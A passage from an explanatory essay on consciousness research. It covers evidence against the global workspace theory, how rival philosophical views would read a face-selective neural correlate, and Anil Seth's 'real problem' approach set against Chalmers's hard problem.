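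Some of the most relevant recent evidence comes from experiments outside these contests. *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision* reports that frontal and parietal areas represent pictures people do not consciously see in much the same way as pictures they do see. It concludes that these areas probably do not make information conscious by broadcasting it. This challenges the workspace theory, though an area could carry information that never becomes available to the rest of the brain. Areas that closely follow perception raise a similar difficulty. A preprint described in The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) found that awareness of an image does not always coincide with the cortical activity that tracks it.

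### One result, three interpretations

Suppose better experiments confirm the finding about the eight face-selective electrodes, and activity of this kind turns out to be the correlate of seeing a face. The activity lasts as long as the face is visible, whether that is half a second or a second and a half.

A type-B materialist would say that the experience is this activity, so the two last equally long. Chalmers would say that a psychophysical law connects them, and that structural coherence had led him to expect such a match. Dennett would have said that the activity explains how people keep track of a face and talk about it, and that nothing else needs explaining. All three would expect the same recording from the next patient, and would have looked for the correlate elsewhere if none of the electrodes had stayed active.

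Chalmers and Dehaene both co-wrote the *Nature* paper on the Cogitate study, although Dehaene has predicted that the hard problem will evaporate as scientists explain more of what the brain does. They could agree on the experiment because it did not depend on whether the link between brain and experience is fundamental. Even if the results had fully supported IIT, they would not have settled that question, since one can read IIT's formula either as a law or as an identity.

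### Seth's "real problem"

Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, describe a field in "an uneasy stasis". They cite one review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and another that examined experiments on the main theories. Only 35 per cent of those experiments were designed to test a theory's predictions, 7 per cent tested more than one theory, and 15 per cent challenged a theory. They recommend more adversarial collaborations, more experiments that intervene in the brain, and closer attention to what experiences are like. They also hope for a test that could show whether a patient, an animal or a machine is conscious.

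Melvyn Goodale, who studied the patient D.F. with David Milner, and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued in October 2026 that grand theories of consciousness have not proved useful. Highfield (2026) reports in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* that the working title of their paper was "All Theories of Consciousness Are Bullshit".

Seth thinks researchers can make progress without first answering Chalmers. His alternative, which he calls the "real problem", is to explain, predict and control the properties of experience by studying the brain and body, without asking why there is any experience at all. In his book *Being You*, he divides this work into conscious level, conscious content and the conscious self (reviewed in Lundh, 2026), and approaches all three through the brain's predictions. For example, he argues that a tomato looks like a solid object with a back,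 although only its front is visible, because the brain predicts how the view would change if the person moved around it.

Seth expects the hard problem to fade as scientists explain more of the properties of experience, just as the mystery of life faded. Dennett used the same comparison, but Seth needs only the weaker claim that nobody can tell in advance what will still seem puzzling once those properties have been explained. That claim is a sensible reason to continue the research, and Chalmers's reply that the vitalists were puzzled about how living things perform their functions does not count against it.

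A nonreductionist can accept everything Seth says about the tomato. His explanation, like that of the structure of colour experience, assumes that there is an experience. It also connects a feature of that experience with a brain process, which is the sort of evidence Chalmers wants for his laws. In 2018 he said that consciousness might be fundamental and have no explanation, but that "we won't know until we try", and that scientists would learn a great deal anyway.

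Seth's book also suggests that some question will remain. *Being You* opens with a scientist offering to replace your brain with a machine that is its equal in every way, so that nobody could tell the difference from the outside. But the scientist cannot guarantee that you would still have experiences. Someone who thought that experience depended only on what a system can do would see no reason for doubt. Seth could reply that the machine might differ from a brain on the inside, and that a good enough account of the properties of experience would show which differences matter. But that account would have to state which physical processes are sufficient for experience, and such a statement is a bridge principle.

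If people did stop asking the question, the reason would also be unclear. They might have realized that the question was confused or become used to a basic law, as most people have with gravity.
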